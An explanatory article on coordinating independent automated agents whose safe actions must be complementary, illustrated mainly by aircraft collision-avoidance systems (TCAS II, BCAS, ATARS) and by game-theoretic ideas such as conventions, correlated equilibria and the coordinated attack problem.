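# Coordinating independent automated agents whose safe actions must be complementary

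## When each agent's safe action depends on the other's

Independent agents are harder to coordinate when no action is safe or unsafe by itself. For example, when two aircraft approach each other at the same height, climbing is safe for the first if the second descends, but fatal if the second also climbs. Such actions are complementary, meaning they are safe only as a matching pair. Each agent has to choose an action that fits the other's, which it does not control and often cannot see.

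These agents are increasingly machines, and they act for different principals, meaning the people or organisations on whose behalf an agent acts. Two airliners usually belong to two airlines, and two satellites may belong to operators in different countries. Aviation has worked on the problem longest. Work on a collision avoidance device began in earnest after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Large passenger aircraft now carry a system called TCAS II. According to a booklet on the system from the FAA, the United States aviation regulator, the first collision avoidance designs were passive and did not cooperate with one another. Such a device could detect the other aircraft but could not settle which of the two should climb. The FAA says these designs proved impractical largely because the two aircraft needed a reliable link to coordinate manoeuvres that did not conflict.

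### Two aircraft with 35 seconds left

When two airliners are flying level and head-on at 30,000 feet, TCAS II issues its instruction to the pilot, called a resolution advisory, about 35 seconds before their closest approach. The FAA expects the pilot to begin responding within five seconds, accelerating at 0.25 g until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) used the same pilot response in simulations at MIT.

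The rest is school mechanics. A rate of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, and 0.25 g is about 8 feet per second squared, so the aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach its rate and covers some 39 feet in doing so. It then has 26.9 seconds left at 25 feet per second, which adds 672 feet. The total is about 710 feet. The vertical gap at the closest point depends on both choices:

| | Second aircraft climbs | Second aircraft descends |
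|---|---|---|
| **First aircraft climbs** | 0 feet | about 1,420 feet |
| **First aircraft descends** | about 1,420 feet | 0 feet |

If one aircraft climbs or descends and the other holds its level, the gap is about 710 feet. That is more than the TCAS II target of 600 feet at this height, and far more than the gap in a near mid-air collision, which Asmar defines as less than 100 feet vertically and within 500 feet horizontally. One manoeuvre is therefore enough, and two opposite ones are better. But if one aircraft is already climbing and the other climbs too, the second manoeuvre cancels the separation gained from the first.

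The table describes a game with two good Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. If the first aircraft climbs and the second descends, either would reduce the gap to zero by switching, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Because the two equilibria are equally good, any argument for one pilot to climb applies equally to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two friends who want to dine together at either of two equally attractive restaurants and cannot call each other. Neither rationality nor the situation favours one restaurant. In the most ambitious attempt to derive a unique answer from reason alone, by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1988, each friend chooses at random.

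Random choice works badly for aircraft. If each pilot flips a separate fair coin, two of the four equally likely combinations end in a collision, and the other two leave a gap of 1,420 feet. The average gap is 710 feet, which is the gap that results every time if only one pilot moves.

### Breaking the symmetry

Symmetry breaking is any means by which agents in identical positions come to choose different actions. Computer scientists have studied a simple case in which identical processors arranged in a ring must elect one of their number as leader. Dana Angluin proved that no single deterministic program can do this on rings of every size. A proof in the textbook chapter *Leader Election* shows why, for processors that work in step. They all start in the same state. In each round they all send the same messages, receive the same messages and carry out the same computation, so they all end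 the round in the same state. Therefore, if one declares itself leader, all the others do too.

The agents, or the positions they occupy, must differ in some way. Two drivers who meet head-on already face opposite ways, so one's right is the other's left, and both can pass safely by obeying the same rule, "keep right." A shared rule such as "climb" would not separate two pilots vertically, because up is the same direction for both.

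A fixed label is the simplest substitute. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, note that if every processor has a unique number, the one with the highest can serve as leader. Two aircraft could follow a rule that the one with the lower number climbs. The rule is arbitrary, but it works whenever the numbers are unique, each side knows both numbers, and both sides follow the same rule.

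The aircraft's relative altitudes can also determine which one climbs. If one aircraft is already a little higher, it climbs and the lower one descends. TCAS II projects the paths of both aircraft and normally selects a manoeuvre that does not take its own aircraft through the other's altitude. This works well when the difference in height is large, but it can fail when the difference is small, because the two aircraft use different measurements. Suppose each measures its own altitude to the foot but receives the other's rounded to the nearest 25 feet. One is at 30,004 feet and the other at 30,010, so both transmit 30,000. Each system then calculates that its own aircraft is slightly higher, and both select a climb.

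Two aircraft can coordinate by message: the first to choose a direction announces it, and the second takes the other. The proof about identical processors still applies, because if both announce "climbing" at the same instant, the conflict remains. In practice, one aircraft usually detects the threat a moment before the other. TCAS II, which relies on such messages, uses a fixed label to break the tie when the difference in timing doesn't.

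A single decider can instead choose both agents' actions, as an air traffic controller does for two aircraft, so that neither agent has to guess what the other will do. This requires that the orders reach both agents and that there be only one decider. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, a controller and an onboard collision-avoidance system gave the same crew opposite orders.

Finally, the agents can choose at random and try again after a tie. In the procedure of Itai and Rodeh, two processors each volunteer with probability one half, and they repeat until exactly one volunteers. This takes two rounds on average. Ten failures in a row occur only once in 1,024 attempts, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees success. In the example, each aircraft loses 25 feet for every second of delay. If the machines drew once a second and alerted the pilots only after the draws differed, the aircraft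 would lose about 50 of their 710 feet on average, which seems tolerable. If the pilots had to fly every failed draw, they would soon run out of time.

### Convention, focal point and correlated equilibrium

Philosophers and economists have names for several of these devices. One is convention, which the philosopher David Lewis defined in 1969 in an account that *Convention for One* (2026) calls arguably still the received view. For Lewis, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if all of them conform, expect the others to conform and have roughly the same preferences over the outcomes. Each must also prefer that everyone conform, given that nearly everyone does, and there must be an alternative regularity that they would have preferred to follow if nearly everyone had followed it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone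 knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. "The lower number climbs" qualifies, with "the higher number climbs" as its alternative, but "always climb" does not, because a pilot who follows it would prefer that the other pilot not follow it.

A focal point is an option that stands out, so that people converge on it without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York City without conferring beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that noticing the salient option gives no reason to choose it unless one can already assume that others will choose it too. When safe actions must be complementary, the focal point has to be an assignment of roles rather than a single action. If climbing stands out because it leads away from the ground, it stands out to both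 pilots, and both may climb.

In a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, players tie their actions to a shared random signal instead of tossing separate coins, and none gains by ignoring the signal while the others follow it. A traffic light is one such signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two friends who prefer different restaurants but would rather meet than not. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 for not meeting. In the equilibrium where they randomise separately, they often miss each other and each averages two thirds, compared with one and a half when both follow a single coin toss. For the two aircraft, a shared coin that decides which one climbs and which descends cuts the failure rate from one half to zero. The pilots need not see the coin, since a referee could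 toss it and privately tell each of them only "climb" or "descend".

### What messages cannot secure

Labels, rules and shared coins all require both sides to have the same information, and the natural way to arrange that is to send it. A result from distributed computing limits what sending information can achieve. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, present this result through the coordinated attack problem, which they credit to Jim Gray (1978). Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either division will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will.

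General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A cannot attack until B confirms receipt, since the messenger may not have arrived. B confirms, but cannot attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so A must confirm the confirmation.

We can prove that this never ends by induction on the number of messages delivered. With none delivered, B knows of no plan. Assume that k messages are too few, and suppose that k + 1 would be enough. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that either both attack or neither does, the receiver must attack even if that message is lost. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. So no finite exchange suffices, even if every message happens to arrive. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge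 ("A knows that B knows that ..."), and a guaranteed joint attack requires all the levels at once, which is called common knowledge.

This theorem should trouble an engineer less than it first appears to, at least for aircraft. The generals insist on certainty because acting alone is a disaster for them, but an aircraft that moves alone still gains 710 feet. It can announce its choice, start moving and keep repeating the announcement without waiting for a reply. If the channel loses one message in ten, independently, the chance that ten repetitions all fail is one in ten billion, although under the theorem it can't be reduced to zero.

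The theoretical literature has moved the same way, though with some disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a version by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which two people confirm a meeting by automatic e-mail replies, each of which has a small chance of being lost. However many confirmations arrive, the rational choice is the cautious one, just as if no message had arrived. Rubinstein found this hard to reconcile with intuition. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that the fault is in the models, which assume that the agents have common knowledge of their own rationality and therefore predict failure where coordinating would be rational. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet weakened the requirement from common knowledge to a shared belief of sufficiently high probability. High probability is also the more useful standard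 for collision avoidance, where the question is how often a system fails.

### Shared and opposed interests

In all the cases so far, the two sides want the same outcome. This distinguishes the problem from others also called cooperation, and it determines which remedies can work. In a pure coordination game, each pilot has every reason to announce a choice truthfully and to believe the other's announcement.

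In the game called Hawk-Dove or Chicken, two parties want the same item. A party that fights takes all of it if the other yields, but they waste part of its value if both fight. The parties again need to take opposite actions, but each wants to be the fighter, so announcing a plan to fight is a threat that each wants to make first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting never leaves a player worse off than cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Dilemmas over a shared resource, such as a fishery that each boat has an incentive to overfish, have the same structure with more players. In these dilemmas, the parties may know exactly what they should do together and still not do it. They need a change in incentives, such as a penalty or the prospect of future dealings, which a better message format will not provide.

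Real encounters can shift from the first kind towards the others. Since only one agent needs to move in the example, and moving uses fuel, each operator may prefer that the other move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone call that gets cut off, where each person would rather the other call back and pay. If both call, they get a busy signal, and if neither calls, they don't talk. Both care far more about talking than about the bill, so even a crude rule such as "whoever called first calls again" settles it. Such a rule becomes less reliable the more an operator loses by moving, relative to what it loses if coordination fails.

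### Why separate principals make it harder

A designer responsible for both agents can include the asymmetry in their design, but separate designers may choose different ones. Suppose one manufacturer has the aircraft with the lower number climb, and another has the aircraft with the higher number climb. Each rule is safe within its own fleet, so no amount of in-house testing would reveal the conflict. But when aircraft from the two fleets meet, they always both climb or both descend, whereas coin flips would have sent them in opposite directions half the time.

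Aviation has faced milder forms of this problem. The collision avoidance systems that several manufacturers built around 1970 could protect an aircraft only against others carrying the same equipment, which the FAA lists among their drawbacks. New systems must also work with those already in use. When Asmar worked on ACAS X, the family of systems succeeding TCAS II, he had to keep TCAS II's communication link and set of advisories because the two would share the same airspace.

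Private information is the second obstacle. As Halpern and Moses observe, an agent can act only on its local information, which may omit the most important facts. Some airliners cannot climb at the required rate at high altitude, or with flaps and landing gear in certain positions. Only one of the two equilibria is then available, and the other aircraft cannot know this unless it is told. Even when both sides share all their information, rounded altitudes can mislead them, as in the case of the two aircraft six feet apart.

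The third obstacle is the lack of a common superior, someone with authority over both principals who can pick one equilibrium and impose it. Groups often settle on a convention without one. Prisoners of war have adopted cigarettes as money, and in many formal models of repeated play a convention emerges from experience, with chance determining which one. But players who learn from experience miscoordinate in the early rounds. In collision avoidance, that could cause a crash, so the convention has to be in place before the first encounter. American airspace did have a common superior. After an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required certain aircraft, including foreign ones, to carry TCAS II.

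## Ground and airborne systems advising the same aircraft: the conflict indicator register

Before it settled on TCAS II, the FAA planned for each aircraft to receive advice from two automated systems. The Beacon Collision Avoidance System (BCAS) was an onboard unit that interrogated nearby aircraft's transponders, the radios that answer air traffic control radar. The Automatic Traffic Advisory and Resolution Service (ATARS) was a network of computers at radar sites that would send instructions to a cockpit display by data link. Either system could issue a command to climb or descend. The designers therefore had to ensure both that the two aircraft in an encounter received complementary commands and that each crew could obey the commands from BCAS and ATARS at the same time.

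ATARS had the better view of an encounter. *Automatic Traffic Advisory and Resolution Service (ATARS) Multi-Site Algorithms* (Lentz, Love and colleagues, 1980) specified that the ground computer would track every aircraft in its area, model the manoeuvres open to both aircraft in a conflict and select the safest. It could order turns as well as climbs and descents, and it alone decided for both aircraft. Its weakness was coverage, because radar cannot follow aircraft below its horizon and a low-flying aircraft might appear too late for ATARS to act.

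*FAA BCAS Concept* (Koenke, 1978) presented BCAS as a backup to air traffic control that would operate in all airspace. But Active BCAS, the version the FAA was testing, could not measure the direction of another aircraft, so it issued only vertical commands and could not calculate whether the other aircraft would pass safely to one side.

### Dividing the sky around a radar site

The designers wanted only one system to handle each conflict, and they assigned conflicts mainly by the aircraft's location. Billmann, Thomas and Windle (1982), in *Active Beacon Collision Avoidance Logic Evaluation*, tested this scheme for the FAA with a simplified map. ATARS covered aircraft out to 50 nautical miles from a radar site, above a floor that rose with distance and reached about 3,750 feet at the edge. BCAS operated everywhere beyond 40 nautical miles and at low altitudes closer in. The two systems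 therefore overlapped in a ring 10 nautical miles wide and in a layer one to two thousand feet thick just above the ATARS floor.

In the inner region, where only ATARS was meant to act, the radar site could send a signal that stopped an aircraft's BCAS from interrogating other aircraft. If the aircraft stopped receiving this signal, its BCAS resumed after a set time as a backup.

| Aircraft receiving the command | Other aircraft | System responsible |
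|---|---|---|
| Inner region | Inside ATARS coverage | ATARS |
| Overlap | Inside ATARS coverage | ATARS |
| Overlap | Outside ATARS coverage | BCAS |
| Outside ATARS coverage | Anywhere | BCAS |

The rule applies to each aircraft separately, but it nearly always assigns both aircraft in a pair to the same system. The exception would be a conflict between one aircraft in the inner region and one outside ATARS coverage, where ATARS would control the first and BCAS the second. The designers made the overlap wide enough to prevent this. In one test, two aircraft closed on each other at 820 knots. At that speed they take 44 seconds to close 10 nautical miles, and the first command came 32 seconds before their closest approach.

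The system that started resolving a conflict remained responsible until the conflict ended, even if an aircraft crossed a boundary. Otherwise, a second system could have taken over halfway through a manoeuvre and chosen the opposite direction. If an aircraft left ATARS coverage before the conflict ended, its display held the ATARS command for another 16 seconds.

### Posting a command in the register

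Geography alone could not coordinate the two systems when an aircraft faced two threats at once, because ATARS might be handling one and BCAS the other. Each equipped aircraft therefore carried a conflict indicator register, a small memory that both the ground radar and the BCAS units of other aircraft could read. Each row identified one threat and recorded which system was responsible for it, which manoeuvre that system had selected and when each system had last updated the row. Newer transponders had a unique address, which identified the threat. Older ones had none, so the row listed the threat's range, bearing and altitude, and how fast each was changing.

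When BCAS selected a climb to avoid a threat, it searched the register for a row about that threat and created one if there was none. If the row showed that ATARS had control, BCAS kept exchanging coordination messages but did nothing more to resolve the conflict. Otherwise, it compared the climb with the commands in the other rows. If one of them was incompatible, the older command stood, and BCAS had to recompute its command and try again. ATARS had to do the same when its command was the newer one. The display showed a new command only after this check.

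The vertical part of the compatibility table was as follows:

| New command | Existing: climb | Existing: descend | Existing: don't climb, or limit climb | Existing: don't descend, or limit descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Climb** | Compatible | Not compatible | Not compatible | Compatible |
| **Descend** | Not compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Not compatible |
| **Don't climb, or limit climb** | Not compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
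| **Don't descend, or limit descent** | Compatible | Not compatible | Compatible | Compatible |

"Don't climb" and "don't descend" are compatible because a pilot can obey both by staying level. Left and right turns follow the same pattern, and any turn is compatible with any vertical command. In the full table of eight commands, 12 of the 64 combinations conflict.

This table covers commands for a single aircraft. The test between two aircraft is nearly the reverse, since two climb commands are compatible when both are for the same aircraft but could cause a collision when each is for a different one. BCAS therefore also checked its choice against the other aircraft's intent. If the two were compatible, it kept its choice and sent the other aircraft the complementary sense (the opposite vertical direction). If they conflicted, it used the projected vertical separation to decide whether to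 reverse its choice to complement the other aircraft's established command.

### The 1982 simulation

Billmann and colleagues tested the scheme on a computer at the FAA's Technical Center in Atlantic City, using a program that generates aircraft encounters. They modelled a single radar site. They did not have the full ATARS logic, so they wrote a simpler substitute and examined whether the two systems coordinated properly, but not how much separation ATARS would have achieved.

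The basic scheme worked. In one test, two aircraft flew toward each other at 1,950 feet, one inside ATARS coverage and the other just below its floor. BCAS told the first to descend and the second to climb. The climb carried the second aircraft into ATARS coverage 16 seconds before their closest approach, but BCAS kept control, as the rule required, and the aircraft passed 583 feet apart. When only one aircraft had BCAS, only that one manoeuvred, and they passed 410 feet apart.

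A harder test put a level aircraft between one descending from above and one climbing from below, close to the edge of ATARS coverage. Without intervention, the aircraft in each pair would have reached the same altitude, with all three crossings occurring within a few seconds of each other. For a time, the middle aircraft had commands from both systems. The logic replaced the BCAS climb command with a weaker one that limited descent, which makes sense for an aircraft with traffic above and below. All three pairs gained between 416 and 1,495 feet of vertical separation.

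The register could prevent contradictory commands, but it did not help when only one system detected a danger. This could happen because the two systems had different information. In a simulated encounter, two aircraft at 5,000 feet passed a nautical mile apart, each flying at 180 knots. ATARS calculated that they would miss by more than its threshold of 0.3 nautical miles and issued no command. BCAS, which had no bearing information, ordered a descent 23 seconds before the closest point. According to Billmann and colleagues, at that closing speed BCAS could raise an alarm even for aircraft due to pass 1.9 nautical miles apart. If the other aircraft had a newer transponder, BCAS could detect that ATARS was serving it and suppress the alarm. Billmann and colleagues reported no way to do this for older transponders.

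Another fault came from a flag that BCAS did not always clear. BCAS set the flag whenever it determined that a command was no longer necessary, even if the command belonged to ATARS, but cleared it only if BCAS was responsible for the threat. In one run ATARS was responsible, so the flag was still set when ATARS ended the conflict and deleted its row. BCAS then tried to cancel a command that no longer existed. Finding no row, it created one, recorded itself as responsible and entered a null command with meaningless position data. A second later it could not match those data to anything and created another row, in a cycle that would have continued indefinitely. When the researchers repeated the run with a small code addition that cleared the flag in every case, the false entries stopped.

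### One aircraft entered six times

The most instructive fault involved a threat with an older transponder. The software compared measurements to decide whether a new report referred to an aircraft already in the register. It squared each difference, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results. If the total was above 12, the software treated the report as referring to a different aircraft. Range was measured in nautical miles and had a weight of 25.

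This method assumed that reports arrived every second, as they did from BCAS, but ATARS updated only once every 4 seconds. In the test, a jet flying at 420 knots and a BCAS aircraft flying at 400 knots approached each other almost head-on, closing at 0.2278 nautical miles per second. After one second, the range term would have been 25 × 0.2278², or about 1.3, well within the limit. After 4 seconds, the range had fallen from 8.6562 to 7.7452 nautical miles, and the term was 25 × 0.911², or about 20.7. This was over the limit, so the software treated the jet as a new one even though every other measurement matched perfectly.

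It repeated the mistake at each update. ATARS first ordered a descent 32 seconds before closest approach, and by 12 seconds before it, the single jet had generated six rows, with up to four present at once. At 8 seconds before closest approach, ATARS sent a null command because the aircraft had descended far enough. That command matched no row either, so "descend" stayed on the display. Each old row disappeared only at its 16-second time limit. The last one expired 4 seconds after the aircraft had passed, so the crew saw an obsolete command for 12 seconds.

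The extra descent did no harm in this encounter, but it could have if another aircraft had been below. Under the compatibility table, an old "descend" also blocks a new "climb", so the leftover row would have made either system look for another response to the second threat, even though a climb might have been the best one.

The range term alone exceeded the limit whenever two aircraft closed at more than 624 knots, as two jets meeting head-on easily can. Billmann and colleagues proposed projecting the old entry forward in time before comparing it. Four seconds at 0.2278 nautical miles per second reduces the old range from 8.6562 to 7.745 nautical miles, almost exactly the new measurement. They also proposed ignoring bearing unless both reports came from ATARS, because bearing changes fastest as two aircraft pass each other. Another concern was the opposite error. If ATARS detected one aircraft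 and BCAS detected another with similar measurements, the software could merge them into one threat and ignore the second.

### From two advisers to one

By October 1980, the FAA had already ordered a replacement for the conflict indicator register. The new resolution advisory register was to coordinate commands between ATARS sites and between ATARS and BCAS. Billmann and colleagues expected it to provide basically the same coordination between aircraft, so they thought their corrections still mattered. They also wanted BCAS units to exchange less data, since two units sent each other every row of their registers but each used only the row about itself.

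Before the new register was ready, Lentz and colleagues revised the ground software so that it no longer depended on reading the old one. This interim version assumed that no aircraft carried BCAS. Neighbouring ATARS sites now had to coordinate over ground lines, and losing a line could leave an aircraft with duplicate or conflicting commands. Even with the line working, two sites could claim the same conflict at the same moment, with their messages crossing on the way. This is another case of a tie between simultaneous announcements. To break it, each site checked for a rival claim and applied a fixed priority order based on site numbers.

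None of this entered service. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1989) reports that BCAS caused too much radio interference in busy airspace and that the solution required expensive ground equipment. In June 1981, FAA head J. Lynn Helms announced that the agency would concentrate on TCAS, an improved air-to-air version that would suit dense traffic and need no ground equipment. This allowed the FAA to stop developing ATARS, which was very expensive, and to simplify the new transponders, which no longer had to support it. The decision seems to have been based on cost rather than on the coordination faults. Most of the faults had modest software fixes, and the simulation report came out 18 months after Helms's announcement.

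Dropping ATARS removed the boundary around each radar site, the rules for dividing responsibility across it, the mismatch between 1-second and 4-second updates, and the conflicts between ground sites. It also removed the only automated system that could choose maneuvers for both aircraft. Two airborne units, neither with authority over the other, now had to agree by message on which aircraft would climb.

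After the FAA cancelled ATARS, the human controller remained as a second adviser who could still order a crew to climb or descend, but would not get the warning planned under ATARS. When two aircraft under air traffic control came into conflict, the controller would have received a message showing the commands that ATARS intended for both. If nobody acted, the pilots would have received those commands about 20 seconds later. Lentz and colleagues had also designed the ground computer to read the register and tell the controller which commands either system had actually delivered.

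## How two TCAS II units agree on who climbs

Each TCAS II unit tracks the traffic around it, decides for itself when another aircraft is a threat, and chooses whether to pass above or below. To coordinate, it then sends the other aircraft a short message that rules out one direction. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft's transponder addresses determine which unit changes its choice.

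### Detecting the threat

Newer transponders, known as Mode S, broadcast their aircraft's address about once a second. A TCAS II unit uses the address to interrogate that aircraft directly. The unit calculates the distance from the time the reply takes, reads the altitude from the reply, and compares successive replies to find how fast the two aircraft are closing.

From these the unit estimates how many seconds remain until closest approach. Engineers call the estimate tau, an idea that the FAA credits to John S. Morrell of Bendix. It has a horizontal and a vertical form:

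Range tau = distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3,600

Vertical tau = altitude difference (feet) ÷ vertical closing speed (feet per minute) × 60

The thresholds depend on altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet they are:

| | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Tau | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Fixed distance | 1.30 nautical miles | 1.10 nautical miles |
| Fixed altitude difference | 850 feet | 700 feet |
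| Vertical separation sought | none | 600 feet |

A traffic advisory only warns the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare. When two airliners approach head-on at 450 knots each, the traffic advisory comes at a distance of 12 nautical miles and the resolution advisory at 8.75 nautical miles. Close to the ground, the resolution threshold falls to 15 seconds because longer warning times bring more unnecessary advisories.

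The fixed distance is for slow encounters. If one aircraft overtakes another by 20 knots, range tau does not fall to 35 seconds until they are about 1,200 feet apart. The fixed distance makes the unit act no later than when they are 1.10 nautical miles apart. The fixed altitude difference serves the same purpose for two aircraft in level flight, whose vertical closing speed is zero.

The unit issues an advisory only when both the horizontal and the vertical test are met. Neither test considers the crew's intentions. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, explains that the unit ignores the controller's clearance and the autopilot settings to stay independent of them. For example, an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute is 33 seconds from the altitude of another aircraft 1,100 feet above it, so the unit may issue an advisory even if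 the crew is about to level off at a safe height.

### Choosing a direction, then a rate

When a unit has declared a threat and the other aircraft has not already ruled out a direction, the unit projects the threat's path to closest approach. It then models its own aircraft climbing and descending, using the standard pilot response, and compares the vertical gap each would leave. It normally selects the direction with the larger gap, but avoids crossing the threat's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.

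Suppose a TCAS II unit's own aircraft is level at 30,000 feet, and the threat is 250 feet higher and descending at 600 feet per minute. In 35 seconds the threat will be at 29,900 feet. The unit's aircraft can reach about 30,710 feet by climbing or 29,290 by descending, so a climb would leave 810 feet of vertical separation and a descent 610. The unit selects the descent, because 610 feet is enough and a climb would cross the threat's altitude. The descent leaves 200 feet less separation on the projected path, but it is safer if the projection is wrong and the threat levels off. If the threat does so immediately, at 30,250 feet, the descent leaves 960 feet and the climb only 460.

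Sometimes an aircraft has to cross the other's altitude. If the threat is 500 feet above and descending at 1,800 feet per minute, it will reach 29,450 feet. A descent would leave 160 feet of separation and a climb would leave 1,260, so the unit issues a "crossing climb". EUROCONTROL warns that pilots find such advisories less intuitive because they seem to direct them towards the other aircraft.

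After choosing the direction, the unit chooses the advisory's strength, meaning how much the advisory requires of the pilot. The unit picks the least disruptive advisory that still achieves the required separation. For example, an aircraft might be descending at 1,500 feet per minute through 30,800 feet, with level traffic at 30,000 feet. If the pilot responds after five seconds and stops the descent at 0.25 g, the aircraft loses another 164 feet and passes 636 feet above the traffic. "Level off" is therefore enough, and the unit does not order a climb.

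Earlier versions could also limit a descent, for example to 1,000 feet per minute, with the words "adjust vertical speed". Some pilots responded by increasing their vertical speed. The current version, 7.1, instructs pilots to level off instead, even where a smaller correction would be enough.

### What the message contains

Before choosing a direction, a unit checks whether the other aircraft has already sent it a coordination message. If so, it takes the direction the message leaves open. If not, it chooses based on the geometry of the encounter, as it would against an aircraft without TCAS II. It then sends its own message and repeats it at least once a second until the advisory ends.

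The message is a prohibition. A unit that has chosen to pass above sends "do not pass above", which leaves the other aircraft only the downward sense. According to Asmar, the message can contain only a prohibition on one sense or the other, a cancellation of an earlier prohibition, and a few bits for checking that these fields are consistent. The conflict indicator register held far more information, and the receiving unit has no table of compatible commands to consult.

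An aircraft told not to pass above another can sometimes still climb. The downward advisories in TCAS II include limits such as "do not climb faster than 1,000 feet per minute", so an aircraft well below the other can comply while climbing slowly.

Each message goes to a single aircraft, identified by its transponder address. SLCAA's *Part 10D Surveillance and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), Sierra Leone's version of the international standard, defines the address as a unique combination of 24 bits. The aircraft with the lower address is the priority aircraft and the other is the yielding aircraft, but these roles matter only if their choices clash.

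### The ordinary case, second by second

In most encounters one unit declares the threat slightly before the other. Take the two head-on airliners again, both level near 30,000 feet, and let the yielding aircraft's unit be first:

| Seconds to closest approach | Priority aircraft (lower address) | Yielding aircraft (higher address) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 35 | No threat declared yet | Declares a threat, finds no message, selects a climb and sends "do not pass above" |
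| 34 | Declares a threat, finds the message, selects a descent and sends "do not pass below" | Keeps its climb and repeats its message |
| 33 onwards | Repeats its message every second | Repeats its message every second |
| 30 | Pilot has not yet responded | Pilot starts to climb |
| 29 | Pilot starts to descend | Climb continues |
| 16 | Gap reaches 600 feet, advisory weakens to "level off" | Gap reaches 600 feet, advisory weakens to "level off" |
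| 0, then opening | "Clear of conflict" | "Clear of conflict" |

When the yielding aircraft issues the first advisory, the priority aircraft's first advisory must be compatible with it. Asmar describes this as an exception to the usual order of authority. The crew that received the earlier advisory may already be responding, and changing it would waste the height gained.

The weakening at 16 seconds also keeps the aircraft from reaching the 1,420 feet of vertical separation that two sustained manoeuvres would produce. Once the gap reaches the required 600 feet, the weakening is meant to keep both aircraft near their original altitudes, where the controller expects them.

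### The tie, second by second

A tie occurs only if both units declare the threat before either has a message from the other, and both choose the same direction. The radio link adds little delay. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (Welch and Orlando, 1983) gives the link's speed as four million bits per second and its longest message as 112 bits, so the data take 28 millionths of a second to send. But the units update their decisions only about once a second, which leaves much more time for a tie to occur.

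The choices are most likely to clash when the aircraft are nearly level, as in the earlier example where rounded altitudes led both units to select a climb. That encounter would run as follows:

| Seconds to closest approach | Priority aircraft (lower address) | Yielding aircraft (higher address) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Selects a climb and sends "do not pass above" | Selects a climb and sends "do not pass above" |
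| 34 | Keeps its climb despite the conflicting message | Changes to a descent, announces "Descend, descend NOW" and sends "do not pass below" |
| 31.5 | Pilot has not yet responded | Pilot starts to descend |
| 30 | Pilot starts to climb | Descent continues |

Only one aircraft may switch from a climb to a descent, because if both did, they would both descend. The address rule ensures this without another exchange of messages. Asmar shows the same sequence in a simulated ACAS X encounter, where both aircraft select a climb and the yielding aircraft switches to a descent one second later.

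The tie only slightly reduces the vertical gap between the aircraft. Pilots have five seconds to respond to a first advisory but only two and a half to respond to a reversal, so the yielding aircraft's pilot may not have acted on the first advisory when the second arrives. Even if this pilot starts climbing the instant the first advisory appears, takes the full two and a half seconds to respond to the reversal, and then changes direction at a third of a g, the gap is still about 1,330 feet, with both aircraft holding their vertical rates until they pass. That is only some 90 feet less than without the tie. Confusion is probably the bigger problem, because one crew receives opposite instructions a second apart.

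TCAS II first uses the geometry of the encounter to decide which aircraft climbs, and uses the addresses only when the geometry leads both units to the same choice. If the aircraft with the lower-numbered address always climbed, the higher aircraft would have to descend through the other's altitude in about half of all encounters, because addresses are unrelated to altitude.

### What the units do not exchange

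Each unit measures the distance between the aircraft independently and has a more precise reading of its own aircraft's altitude than of the other's, so the two never agree on where the aircraft are. EUROCONTROL considers it normal for them to assess an encounter slightly differently. The protocol tolerates these differences because the units need to agree only on which aircraft goes above.

The first unit's choice normally binds the second without negotiation, even if the second has better measurements. Suppose two level aircraft are 40 feet apart vertically and a measurement error leads the lower one to choose to climb. The higher one must then descend, and they pass through the same altitude while still several miles apart horizontally. If they hold their rates, they end up 1,380 feet apart vertically instead of the 1,460 that the better assignment would have given. Losing 80 feet is much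 less dangerous than having both aircraft climb because their units disagree. According to the FAA, since version 7.0 a unit may override the other's choice if that choice would make the aircraft cross altitudes and certain other conditions are met.

The messages also do not specify how strong a manoeuvre should be. Neither unit can request a faster climb from the other, or report that its own aircraft can manage only half the usual rate. Each unit chooses the strength of its own advisory from the geometry of the encounter, and in the head-on case both may order a full manoeuvre when one would have been enough. Leaving out strength does help an aircraft that cannot climb, because it can still comply with "do not pass below" by following a weaker upward advisory such as "do not descend", whereas it could not obey an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute.

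The message includes the direction a unit has selected, but not what its pilot is doing. A unit can infer whether the other pilot is complying only from that aircraft's movement, and this limitation led to later changes in the rules for reversals.

### When a message is late or lost

Interference can destroy a message, but it is unlikely to turn "do not pass above" into its opposite. Welch and Orlando explain that the link combines the address with an error check, so an error anywhere in the message changes the address the receiver decodes. The transponder then ignores the message because it seems to be meant for another aircraft, and a missing message is easier to handle than a false one.

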